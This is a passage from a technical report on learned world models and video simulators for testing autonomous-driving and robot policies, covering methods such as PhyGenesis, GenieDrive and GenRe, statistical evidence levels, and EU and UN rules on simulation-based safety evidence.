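To check that the frames match the map, NVIDIA ran a lane detector on them. The final model scored 0.828 out of 1. With a faster decoder, which NVIDIA uses for real-time simulation, the score fell only to 0.813, while the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD, lower is better) rose from 24.8 to 45.4. The map therefore kept the road layout steady even when the picture quality dropped. NVIDIA gives no detector scores for real video, so it's unclear how many of the remaining errors come from the detector.

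The design also delays reactions. The four-camera version generates video in blocks of 16 frames, or 533 milliseconds, and AlpaSim has to fix every road user's path before each block starts. If a pedestrian steps out at the start of a block, neither the policy nor the simulated drivers can respond until the next one. In the earlier pedestrian example, braking half a second late used up the whole safety margin, so a policy could fail in this simulator because of a delay that it would not have on the road. The single-camera version halves the delay by generating eight frames at a time.

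The images can only be as accurate as the map, so a misplaced box puts a car in the wrong place. Only the video model controls an object without a box, such as the pasted animal. Boxes also don't show dents, so the map shows where a car goes after a crash but not the damage. *Physical Informed Driving World Models* gives its video model extra guidance, including each vehicle's 3D motion and box coordinates that help determine which vehicles block others from view. This should help the model follow the map, but it does not correct errors in the map.

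### Correcting impossible paths before drawing them

If a policy's path runs through a lorry, the map shows two overlapping boxes and the video model has to draw them. *Toward Physically Consistent Driving Video World Models under Challenging Trajectories* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents PhyGenesis, in which a network corrects such paths before a video generator draws the result.

The correction network receives the first camera images, the road map and each vehicle's planned path as a series of points on the ground. It combines each path with the map, the other vehicle's path and image features from the places the path crosses. For each of 36 frames, it outputs the vehicle's position in three dimensions and its three rotation angles, because a crash can tilt or lift a car. An ordinary output layer made cars slow down gradually after an impact, so Zhou and colleagues replaced it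 with one that treats each time step separately, which reproduces a sudden stop.

To train the network, they needed pairs of impossible and possible paths. They changed the routes and speeds of cars in the CARLA simulator to cause crashes and road departures. For each crash, they kept the recorded path up to the impact and then extended it at the same velocity, so that the car drove straight through whatever it had hit. The network learned to turn this altered path back into the recorded one by minimising

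L = (1/NT) Σ W_i,t · |predicted − recorded|,

where *N* is the number of vehicles, *T* the number of frames and *W* a weight. The weight increases by a factor of 10 around the impact and by a further factor of 5 for the vehicles involved. Ordinary drives from nuScenes went in unaltered so that the network would learn to leave good paths alone.

The video generator builds on Wan2.1, a general video model. Zhou and colleagues trained it on equal shares of real driving clips and CARLA clips of crashes and other extreme events. The only paths it received during training were recorded ones, so it was never trained to render an impossible path.

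On simulated crashes involving the ego vehicle, correction reduced the average path error, which combines position and angle, from 1.78 to 0.65. For crashes centred on another vehicle, the error fell only from 1.05 to 0.86. The next table shows what each part of the system contributed to the video. An AI judge gave the physics scores, which run from 0 to 1. The last row gives the best result on each measure among three earlier driving models.

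| Version | FVD, ego crashes | Physics, ego crashes | FVD, other crashes | Physics, other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PhyGenesis | 72 | 0.71 | 78 | 0.87 |
| Without path correction | 117 | 0.65 | 89 | 0.85 |
| Without crash clips in training | 82 | 0.71 | 90 | 0.84 |
| Best earlier model | 198 | 0.60 | 129 | 0.70 |

Path correction helped most in ego crashes, and both parts improved FVD. The physics scores are weaker evidence, partly because two of the four judgements they average concern picture quality and stability over time. PhyGenesis also scored slightly lower when it received the recorded paths (0.69 and 0.83) than when it had to correct impossible ones. The recorded paths should be at least as good, so differences of a few hundredths are probably noise.

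In a comparison of the three versions, people also preferred the full one, which won 55% of votes for ego crashes and 57% for the other crashes. The paper's text gives the second figure as 53%, but this doesn't change the order.

The earlier models had problems besides impossible paths. When Zhou and colleagues gave these models the recorded paths, their FVD improved, but four of their six physics scores fell slightly. Either the models draw crashes badly even from correct paths, as Zhou and colleagues believe, or the judge is barely sensitive to the difference. PhyGenesis still beat them when trained without crash clips, so much of its lead may come from Wan2.1, though no version in the comparison left out both parts.

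The network could also have learned to correct a path whenever the images look simulated, because all the altered paths in its training data came from CARLA scenes and all the unaltered ones from real scenes. Zhou and colleagues partly address this with a test on real nuScenes scenes, in which they sped up the ego vehicle until its path caused a collision. PhyGenesis again produced more consistent videos than the earlier models, but the test did not measure how accurate the corrected paths were.

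In one example, a path runs through a guardrail, and the corrected path hits the guardrail and stops. This is more useful for a test than a correction that stops the car before contact, because the crash stays in the results. The simulator would also have to copy the corrected position into its own record, or the video would show the car stopped at the guardrail while the simulator placed it on the other side. Zhou and colleagues tested single clips of about three seconds, not a closed loop, and did not measure how often a real crash remains a crash after correction. The network learned from CARLA how cars slide and rebound, so any error in CARLA's friction could carry over to the corrected paths.

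### Predicting an occupancy grid and then rendering it

Unlike boxes, which cover only the objects that someone has listed, an occupancy grid covers everything around the car. It divides the space into small cells and labels each one as empty or as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes occupancy world models, which predict the next grid from the past grids and the ego vehicle's action. Instead of realistic images, these models output geometry that driving software can use directly, such as which space is free.

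*GenieDrive* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds the images back. One network compresses the current grid into three flat planes, seen from above, the side and the front. A second network repeatedly predicts the next planes from the current ones, the recent history and the driving command. The system turns the predicted planes back into a grid and projects it into each camera view as a picture of coloured labels. A version of Wan2.1 then generates realistic video from these pictures.

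To measure the forecasts, Yang and colleagues use intersection over union:

IoU = cells filled in both grids / cells filled in either grid.

They calculate this for each type of object and average the results. A small position error lowers the score more for small objects than for large ones. If the model places a one-cell-wide pedestrian one cell too far to the left, the pedestrian's IoU is zero.

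| Seconds ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenieDrive | 50.5% | 41.5% | 35.8% | 31.2% | 27.2% | 23.7% |
| Previous best model | 47.6% | 38.6% | 33.0% | 28.6% | 25.3% | 22.6% |

GenieDrive beat the earlier model at every point, but its score still halved in five seconds. Compression explains little of this, since a grid that GenieDrive compresses and restores without forecasting scores 86%. Part of the decline is unavoidable. A car at 10 metres per second covers 60 metres in six seconds, so by then much of the grid shows street that was out of range at the start, and other drivers may do something different from the recording. The rest comes from errors building up in the grid, as they do in video models. *OccSim* (2026) proposes simulating occupancy over several kilometres, which would take minutes to drive at 10 metres per second.

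The grid improved short videos. Over eight frames, GenieDrive's FVD was 55.9, compared with 70.5 for UniScene, an earlier model that also generates video from occupancy grids. In one example, GenieDrive followed commands to turn left and right, while the video models Vista and Epona did not.

The results for longer videos are less convincing. Over 241 frames, or about 20 seconds, GenieDrive's FVD was 137, worse than the 95 of MagicDrive-V2, which uses boxes and a road map to guide its video generation. Yang and colleagues also list identical detection scores, to two decimal places, for GenieDrive's 81-frame and 241-frame videos. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the longer videos may not have been scored separately.

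An occupancy grid prevents two solid objects from filling the same cell. But a cell labelled "vehicle" doesn't identify which vehicle fills it, so two cars that touch can still merge into one shape. With cells 40 centimetres wide, a car that stops 20 centimetres short of a pedestrian can also look the same as one that touches them. GenieDrive's training labels come only twice a second, so an impact that lasts a tenth of a second can fall between two labels.

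GenieDrive's occupancy grid contains no mass or friction, and the model learned how the grid changes from nuScenes, which consists almost entirely of safe driving. The model could therefore make a van disappear from the grid before an impact, and the video would not show the collision either. Yang and colleagues did not test GenieDrive on crashes.

The survey also lists practical limits of occupancy models, including the memory that fine grids require and the cost of labelling them. *OccDirector* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these models only forecast from past observations and cannot create a new scenario on request, and it presents a model that generates one from a written description. Yang and colleagues instead let a developer add or remove an object in the grid by hand before rendering the video.

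### Repairing a reconstructed street

Reconstruction simulators avoid forecasting the street altogether because they have a 3D copy of it. Many use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs. Each blob has a position, a size, an orientation, an opacity and a colour. The colour *C* of a pixel is a weighted sum of the colours *c* of the blobs along its line of sight, from front to back:

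C = Σ w_i c_i, with w_i = α_i × (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)…(1 − α_(i−1)),

where *α_i* is how much light blob *i* blocks at that pixel.

The program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, which usually come from a single drive. A misplaced blob may therefore go unnoticed from the recorded path but appear as a smear in mid-air from the next lane. If the smear has an *α* of 0.6 and a solid pedestrian stands behind it, a pixel there takes 60% of its color from the smear and 40% from the pedestrian. A policy that changes lanes could then miss the pedestrian because of a fault in the simulator.

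Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction*, repair these views with generated images. Their system, GenRe, comes from the self-driving company Waabi and two universities, and works in three stages:

1. It renders the scene from viewpoints away from the recorded path, for example three metres to the side.
2. A diffusion model cleans each image, guided by the nearest real photograph and by lidar points projected into the same view.
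3. A second network adjusts the blobs so that they match both the real photographs and the cleaned images. It does this in 12 rounds, and the cleaned images count half as much as the real ones.

The diffusion model runs only before the simulation starts. During the simulation, the policy sees images rendered from a single 3D scene, so a parked van keeps its shape when the car passes it twice. Che and colleagues report that, compared with earlier methods, the repair takes minutes per scene rather than hours and gives better images from new viewpoints.

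NVIDIA also trained a version of OmniDreams to repair reconstructed images during the run. It starts from the damaged image instead of random noise and uses its previous frames to keep the result steady. NVIDIA shows example images but gives no measurements for this version. Repair during the run also requires a video model for every frame, and the four-camera OmniDreams generates only 12 frames per second on a single graphics processor.

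There are no real photographs from most of the new viewpoints, so GenRe's training target there is the diffusion model's own output. If the diffusion model mistakes a thin signpost for a smear and removes it, the second network may remove the post from the 3D scene too. The post would then be missing from every angle, which is harder to notice than a flicker. The same could happen with errors in the hidden side of a van, which the diffusion model has to invent. Repairing the 3D scene also doesn't make traffic react or cars crash realistically, because the simulator moves each vehicle along a path that GenRe doesn't produce.

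### Letting a physics engine compute the motion

A physics engine can keep a cup still until something touches it. *RealWonder* (2026) connects one to a video model. The system converts a robot's commands into joint forces, and the engine calculates how the arm and the objects move. It uses one method for rigid objects and another for elastic objects, cloth and smoke. The engine then produces a rough video and a record of how far each pixel moves between frames, which the video model turns into realistic images. One physics step usually takes less than 2 milliseconds, so the video model limits the system's speed.

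Robot developers use the same approach to produce training data. In *RoboRender* (2026), a simulator runs a task and outputs the distance to every point in view, along with images of the robot alone. A video model then uses a written description to add realistic materials, lighting and backgrounds. Policies trained on these videos control a real robot without further training.

*DemoFoundry* (November 2026) measures how closely such videos follow the simulation. The policy learns from simulated actions paired with generated images, so if the video shows the gripper closing too late, the policy learns the wrong action for that image. The paper's event-alignment score compares the generated and simulated videos at matching moments. The released version of MiniMax H3, a commercial video generator, scored 81.0%, and the version adapted for DemoFoundry scored 95.2%. Some of the adapted model's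 images still don't match the simulation. A tester would need to know whether the mismatches include grasps and releases, because those moments often decide whether a task succeeds.

Some systems avoid this problem by leaving out the video model. *GS-Playground* (2026) combines a physics engine with Gaussian splatting, so the images show the objects where the engine placed them. *RoboSnap* (2026) renders the robot and the objects it handles in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, renders the background with Gaussian splatting, and uses whichever is nearer to the camera at each pixel.

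According to *PhyVisGen* (2026), images combined in this way can't correctly show shadows, reflections and refraction between the objects and the background. If a gripper casts no shadow on the table, the policy has one less clue to the gripper's height. *PhyVisGen* instead traces the paths of light through the whole scene, and uses a simulation that couples the arm and the gripper to handle contact.

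These systems still need the right physical properties, which a photograph shows only indirectly. Suppose that two fingers each press on a cup of mass *m* with force *F*, and that the friction coefficient is *μ*. The cup stays in the grip if

2μF ≥ mg.

A 0.3 kg cup weighs 2.9 newtons, so with a force of 5 newtons per finger, the friction coefficient *μ* must be at least 0.29. If the simulator assumes 0.4 and the real value is 0.25, the simulated robot lifts the cup and the real one drops it. The simulation obeys the laws of mechanics, but its result is as optimistic as the milk carton video. *RoboSnap* compares simulated and real success rates across tasks, which can reveal such errors if the chosen tasks depend on friction.

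### Built-in structure or more data?

Some researchers expect larger models trained on more varied data to make this structure unnecessary. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* credits OpenAI's video generator Sora with popularising the view that general video models trained on enormous amounts of internet video can simulate the world. One argument for this view is that a map or physics engine contains only what its builders included, whereas a video model can also learn from footage of windscreen wipers, wind-blown snow and mattresses tied to car roofs.

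Several results support the case for more varied data. The Wisconsin researchers' model, trained partly on crash videos, generated far more of the real collisions than Vista and GEM did, without using boxes for other road users. In *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2025) report that training a general video model on computer-graphics videos, which keep 3D shapes consistent, improved the physical fidelity of the videos it generated without a graphics engine. OmniDreams handled unusual objects better after NVIDIA trained it to rely less on boxes.

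NVIDIA also built a driving policy from a version of OmniDreams that had not yet learned to use maps and boxes. In AlpaSim, the policy collided in 4.2% of runs, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, which is about five times its size. This suggests that the video model had learned a good deal about traffic without explicit structure. But most of the improvement was in rear collisions, which depend partly on the simulated driver behind. The front-collision rates were nearly the same (0.9% versus 1.0%), so the result is weaker evidence that the model had learned about hazards ahead.

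The evidence that size alone helps is much weaker. The small Cosmos model trained on crash videos did slightly better on momentum than a model seven times its size, and size did not predict which driving models came closest to the real odds in DriveOddsBench. In occupancy forecasting, GenieDrive, with 3.5 million parameters, averaged 42.6% over the first three seconds, while a model with 693 million parameters averaged 34.2%. That comparison uses only 700 training scenes, though, which may be too few for a large model to show an advantage.

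In Kang and colleagues' experiments with simple shapes, larger models still failed outside the range of their training data, which suggests a limit to scaling. Nobody has shown that this limit applies to the largest current models. Developers with a lot of data still give their models explicit structure. NVIDIA, for example, trained OmniDreams on about 21,500 hours of driving and also gives it a lane map and bounding boxes.

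Structure and data correct different errors, so they are only partly alternatives. In PhyGenesis, removing either the path correction or the crash clips made FVD worse. The path correction determines where the cars end up, and the crash clips teach the video model what a crash looks like. More varied data will probably reduce the need for structure in drawing scenes, since video models already draw pedestrians and weather better than reconstruction simulators do.

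Testers would still have a reason to keep the structure, because it gives them distances without estimating them from video, which introduced large errors in Chen and colleagues' crash measurements. AlpaSim can read the distance between two boxes from memory, but the policy reacts to the images, so that distance is useful only if the images match the boxes.

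## When should a world model's test result count as safety evidence?

Long before anyone trained a simulator on video, engineers used verification, validation and accreditation to decide when to trust one. In verification, they check that the program calculates what its designers intended. For example, a braking simulator should stop a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared after exactly 10 metres. In validation, they compare the program with reality. If the real car stops after 10.4 metres on a test track, they decide whether an error of 4% is small enough for their purpose. Accreditation is the formal decision to accept the simulator for a stated use, such as testing emergency braking on dry asphalt below 50 km/h.

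Results from a simulator accredited for dry asphalt are not evidence of safety on snow, however realistic its snow looks. International standards for automated driving similarly require developers to declare the conditions in which a vehicle's system works and to treat everything outside them as a recognised source of risk.

### Why a learned simulator breaks the procedure

Engineers have a reason to trust a physics simulator's predictions of events that nobody has recorded. If its stopping distances are right at 10 and 20 metres per second, they can reasonably trust its prediction of 90 metres at 30 metres per second, because the formula v²/2a still applies if the tyres grip equally well. A world model contains no such formula, so if its training videos include few emergency stops at 30 metres per second, correct results at lower speeds are weak evidence that it will predict the right stopping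 distance at that speed.

Conventional testing uses a trusted simulator to test an untrusted policy, but a world model is a simulator that is itself an untested product of machine learning. In July 2026, Oefinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich called this a trust inversion. They argue that the gap between the world model and reality can't be measured, because no recording exists of the futures it generates.

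This claim is too strong in general, since the Wisconsin researchers measured part of that gap by starting models just before recorded crashes. But it holds for the runs that matter most to a developer, in which a new policy does something the recorded driver did not. The problem is also milder in a reconstruction simulator, where engineers can compare at least the images with the original recording.

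### Actions that human drivers rarely take

A driving world model learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation *o′* given the current observation *o* and the action *a*. Its training data contain only the actions that human drivers chose, so the data support its predictions only where the policy under test acts as those drivers did. Oefinger and colleagues call this limitation the action-coverage gap.

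Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 approaches to a queue of stopped cars, and the driver braked at the last moment in 10 of them. If the policy under test brakes that late in 100 of 10,000 simulated runs, those 100 runs depend on 10 recorded examples. Those runs probably include most of the policy's crashes.

Small gaps in coverage also add up over a run. A 20-second run at ten steps per second has 200 steps. If each step independently had a 99% chance of being well covered by the data, only 13% of runs (0.99²⁰⁰) would be well covered throughout. Successive steps are not independent, so the true share would be higher, but a single unusual action can take the car into a scene that few drivers saw.

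Even an action that is common in the data can mislead the model. Human drivers brake hard mostly because something is in the way. A model trained on recordings of their driving could learn this association and generate a braking car ahead whenever the policy brakes hard, which would be wrong when the policy brakes for no reason.

### Five levels of evidence

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels, numbered 0 to 4. A world model has to meet the requirements of each level before it can reach the next.

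| Level | What a test result can support | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Generation quality | Nothing about the policy | The video looks realistic and stays stable |
| 1. Action-robust | Nothing about the policy | Different commands produce correspondingly different videos |
| 2. Envelope-declared | Claims within declared conditions and a declared run length | Reactions that match real behaviour within those limits, and a detector that refuses inputs outside them |
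| 3. Failure-attributable | The same claims, plus an explanation of failures at and beyond the limits | Known signs of failure outside the limits, and a procedure for separating simulator faults from policy faults |
| 4. Verdict-transfer-validated | Claims that count as safety evidence within the limits | A measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes |

The limits declared in level 2 depend on the world model's training data, so its developers have to discover them, whereas engineers choose a conventional simulator's limits when they design it.

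The ladder's most useful feature is that realistic video and good action-following do not count as safety evidence by themselves. Waymo, for instance, has published striking clips from its world model but none of the measurements that the higher levels require.

The top level requires only a correlation, though. A simulator can rank policies correctly and still miss most of their crashes, so a claim about how often a policy crashes also needs the simulator's collision recall and false collision rate. Oefinger and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their levels are sufficient together and in the right order.

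### The trial on Vista and Epona

To show that developers can apply the ladder, Oefinger and colleagues tested two open driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), on 400 nuScenes clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. They gave each model a path to follow and used the network from ACT-Bench to estimate the path the car took in the generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet Video Distance (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
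| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Videos ending within 3 m of the commanded end point | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista had the better-looking video, and Epona followed actions better. Vista's visual lead was small on the Fréchet Video Distance but clear on a version of it that is more sensitive to faulty motion (51.6 against 86.1). A developer who chose by picture quality could therefore choose the simulator that follows actions less well, which fits the VehDyn results. Two models are too few to tell how often the rankings by picture quality and by action following disagree.

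Both models passed level 1 because they matched the right manoeuvre more often than a model that ignored its commands, which would do so in only one video out of eight. This is a low bar, since Epona passed despite showing the wrong manoeuvre in almost half of its videos.

The last row of the table is the trial's attempt to declare a run length. In the earlier pedestrian example, the car takes two seconds to brake from 10 metres per second, which is within Epona's limit and beyond Vista's. But the 1.8-metre threshold is generous. It is half the width of an American lane, so a car 1.8 metres wide that ends up 1.8 metres too far to one side has half its body in the next lane. The threshold also applies to the average over all 400 clips, so many individual clips exceed it.

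The measurements have limits. The network's estimates are off by 0.77 metres even on real clips. The two models also received their commands in different ways, because the team generated Epona's videos itself but took Vista's from the ACT-Bench release. The team did not compare the models' reactions with real physics or test a detector for unfamiliar inputs, so neither model has met level 2. Under the ladder's rules, a policy's result in either model would not yet count as safety evidence.

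### Detecting runs that the data do not support

Level 2 depends on noticing when a run leaves the declared limits. One way to do this is ensemble disagreement, in which developers train several world models on the same data from different random starting points, then give them all the same scene and action. The models' predictions should agree where the data contain many similar examples and differ where they contain few.

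Traffic complicates this, because a sound model should sometimes generate different futures from the same start. Suppose that model *k* generates a crash in a share *p_k* of its runs from one scene, and *p̄* is the average share. The total variance of the outcome then splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_k(1 − p_k) + variance of p_k.

If two models each generate a crash in half of their runs, the total is 0.25, all of it in the first part, because both models give the same uncertain prediction. If one model always generates a crash and the other never does, the total is again 0.25, but all of it is in the second part, so at least one model is wrong. Sampling one model repeatedly, as Hansen and Wang did for one of their warning signals, can't distinguish these cases.

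Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that their prediction is correct, and Oefinger and colleagues call the method a heuristic. Five models trained on the same fleet data may all make a crossing van vanish, and would then agree on a safe outcome that is wrong.

Conformal prediction gives a real guarantee under one assumption. A developer takes *n* recorded runs that the world model has not trained on and measures its error on each, for example in the gap to the car ahead after two seconds. The developer sorts the errors and takes the one in position

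k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where *α* is the accepted failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and an *α* of 5%, this is the 95th smallest error. If a new run comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than that value in at least 95% of cases. Suppose the value is 1.2 metres. When the model then shows a gap of 3 metres, the tester can assume a real gap between 1.8 and 4.2 metres. When it shows a gap of 1 metre, the tester can't rule out a collision.

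The same calculation can set the threshold for an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. The developer scores each recorded run by how much it differs from the training data, then flags any new run that scores above the threshold. This limits false alarms to 5%, but the alarm may still miss some unfamiliar runs.

The guarantee assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new run could just as well have been one of the recorded ones. A new policy breaks this assumption by driving differently from the people in the recordings, which is when the tester most needs the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all runs. An error rate of 5% allows errors on 50 of 1,000 runs, and if 10 of the 1,000 are dangerous, all 10 could be among those 50.

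A developer can calibrate on dangerous runs alone, but the formula requires at least 19 recorded runs for a 95% guarantee, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%.

Once a detector refuses some runs, the tester has to decide how to count them. Suppose a policy crashes in 5 of 1,000 runs and the detector refuses another 50. Leaving out the refused runs gives a crash rate of 0.53%. But unfamiliar runs may be the dangerous ones, and if all 50 would have ended in a crash, the true rate is 5.5%. An honest result would be a range from 0.5% to 5.5%, even if every accepted run is correct.

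Simulated failures need similar care because many may be duplicates or simulator artefacts. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that testers stop when the evidence from valid runs has converged, rather than relying on the raw number of failures. It tracks how many kinds of failure the valid runs reveal, and accounts for duplicates and artefacts.

### What regulators require

The most detailed legal text is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs EU approval of fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers may use evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, but approval may not rest solely on simulation. The authority must conduct or witness a list of physical tests, including one in which a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h and one in which a car ahead brakes to a standstill.

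The regulation also sets conditions for the simulation, which largely follow the older procedure. The manufacturer has to verify and validate the simulator, justify how much difference from reality it accepts, and estimate the uncertainty of the results. If the uncertainty is large, it has to add safety margins. The assessment ends by defining the "envelope" in which the simulator can support approval.

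These rules apply to "any simulation model or virtual toolchain", so they would cover a world model, although they never mention learned or generated simulators. Several of the rules are hard to apply to a world model.

| EU requirement | Physics simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the code has no numerical or logical flaws | Compare its results with known solutions | Flawless code can run a network that has learned the wrong behaviour |
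| Estimate the uncertainty of calibrated parameters | Give a range for friction or mass | The network's weights have no individual physical meaning |
| Make random models repeatable | Fix the random seed | Fix the random seed, the software and the hardware |
| Compare with real measurements | Repeat the scene on a test track | Do the same, or use recordings left out of training |

Manufacturers must validate a simulator in enough scenarios that it "will perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validated set. The action-coverage gap conflicts directly with this requirement. Meeting it is a reasonable goal for a physics engine, but nothing in a world model's design ensures it.

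*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking, but did not change the conditions for simulation. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance on assessing virtual tests under the rules.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted its first regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must test through simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and their virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, according to *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a report by the Emirati news agency WAM. Manufacturers must also submit a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle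 is safe enough for the market.

According to the forum's March meeting report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and on-road monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This leaves room for evidence from a world model, but the manufacturer has to justify it and the assessor has to judge that justification. A June proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, much as the Munich ladder requires declared limits.

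The official summaries of the UN rules refer to virtual testing in general but don't mention generated worlds. Oefinger and colleagues found a similar gap in technical guidance. A 2024 white paper by the engineering body IEEE lists world models as an emerging simulation technology but sets no criteria for accepting their results.

The United States voted for the UN rules, but the vote doesn't put them into American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own process whether to incorporate the rules. NHTSA asked for public comments on how the draft could relate to future US regulation.

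American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, so there is no federal approval test where a regulator would accept or reject simulation results. NHTSA has reported to Congress on research into verifying and validating simulation models for automated driving. It mostly takes enforcement action after a fault appears on the road, as with Waymo's recalls over floods and construction zones.

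### Where the real crashes would come from

Developers turned to simulation because real crashes are rare, but the upper levels of the ladder require data from real crashes. A developer needs recorded failures to separate simulator faults from policy faults, and real outcomes, including bad ones, to show that simulated outcomes match reality. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that such data are scarce and specific to each kind of machine.

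Testing a world model takes far fewer crashes than measuring a fleet's crash rate. If a model reproduces all 60 real crashes in a test, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its recall, the share of real crashes it reproduces, is at least 95%. A fleet that crashed as often as US drivers would have to drive about 32 million miles to record 60 reported crashes, but developers can also use public collections such as MM-AU, which contains thousands of accident videos. Measuring how often the model invents a collision requires no real crashes. Ordinary drives are plentiful, and if the model invents no collisions in 30,000 of them, its false collision rate is below about 1 in 10,000, with the same confidence.

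Those 60 crashes would have to resemble the ones the tested policy causes, and dashcam videos don't record the driver's exact actions. A developer who trains a model on accident videos to make it less optimistic also can't test it on the same videos.

Staged tests can fill part of the gap, and European approval already requires many of them, including cut-ins so close that a collision can't be avoided. A developer could record such a test with the car's own cameras, give the world model the opening frames and the car's exact actions, and check whether the model also generates the collision. The Wisconsin researchers did something similar with a pulled dummy, though only at low speed and without an impact. But a dummy follows a fixed path, so these tests show little about how a real pedestrian or driver would react.

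Near-misses are more common than crashes, and fleets record them in normal traffic. They can directly reveal when a model is too optimistic. If a car stopped half a metre from a stationary truck and the model shows a gap of three metres, the model has made the situation look safer than it was.

A near-miss can also supply a crash whose outcome is known without anyone having to stage it. Suppose that a car at 10 metres per second started to brake 10.5 metres from the truck and stopped with half a metre to spare. Had it braked 0.2 seconds later, only 8.5 metres would have remained, and it would have hit the truck at

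√(10² − 2 × 5 × 8.5) = 3.9 metres per second.

A developer can have the world model simulate this later braking and check whether the video ends in an impact. The calculation works because the truck is stationary and can't react. If the other vehicle is moving, its driver might brake or swerve, and the outcome becomes uncertain after a second or so.

The EU regulation could help collect such cases, because it counts emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision as safety-relevant occurrences and lets authorities request the data behind a manufacturer's reports. But the yearly reports are expected to give totals per hour or kilometre, which can't be replayed in a simulator.

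Staged tests and near-misses could supply the evidence needed for collisions with stationary or predictable objects, but not for crashes that depend on how several people react to one another, such as one during a forced merge in dense traffic. For those crashes, a safe result in a generated world should not yet count as safety evidence. A simulated crash is still useful because engineers can check it on a test track.
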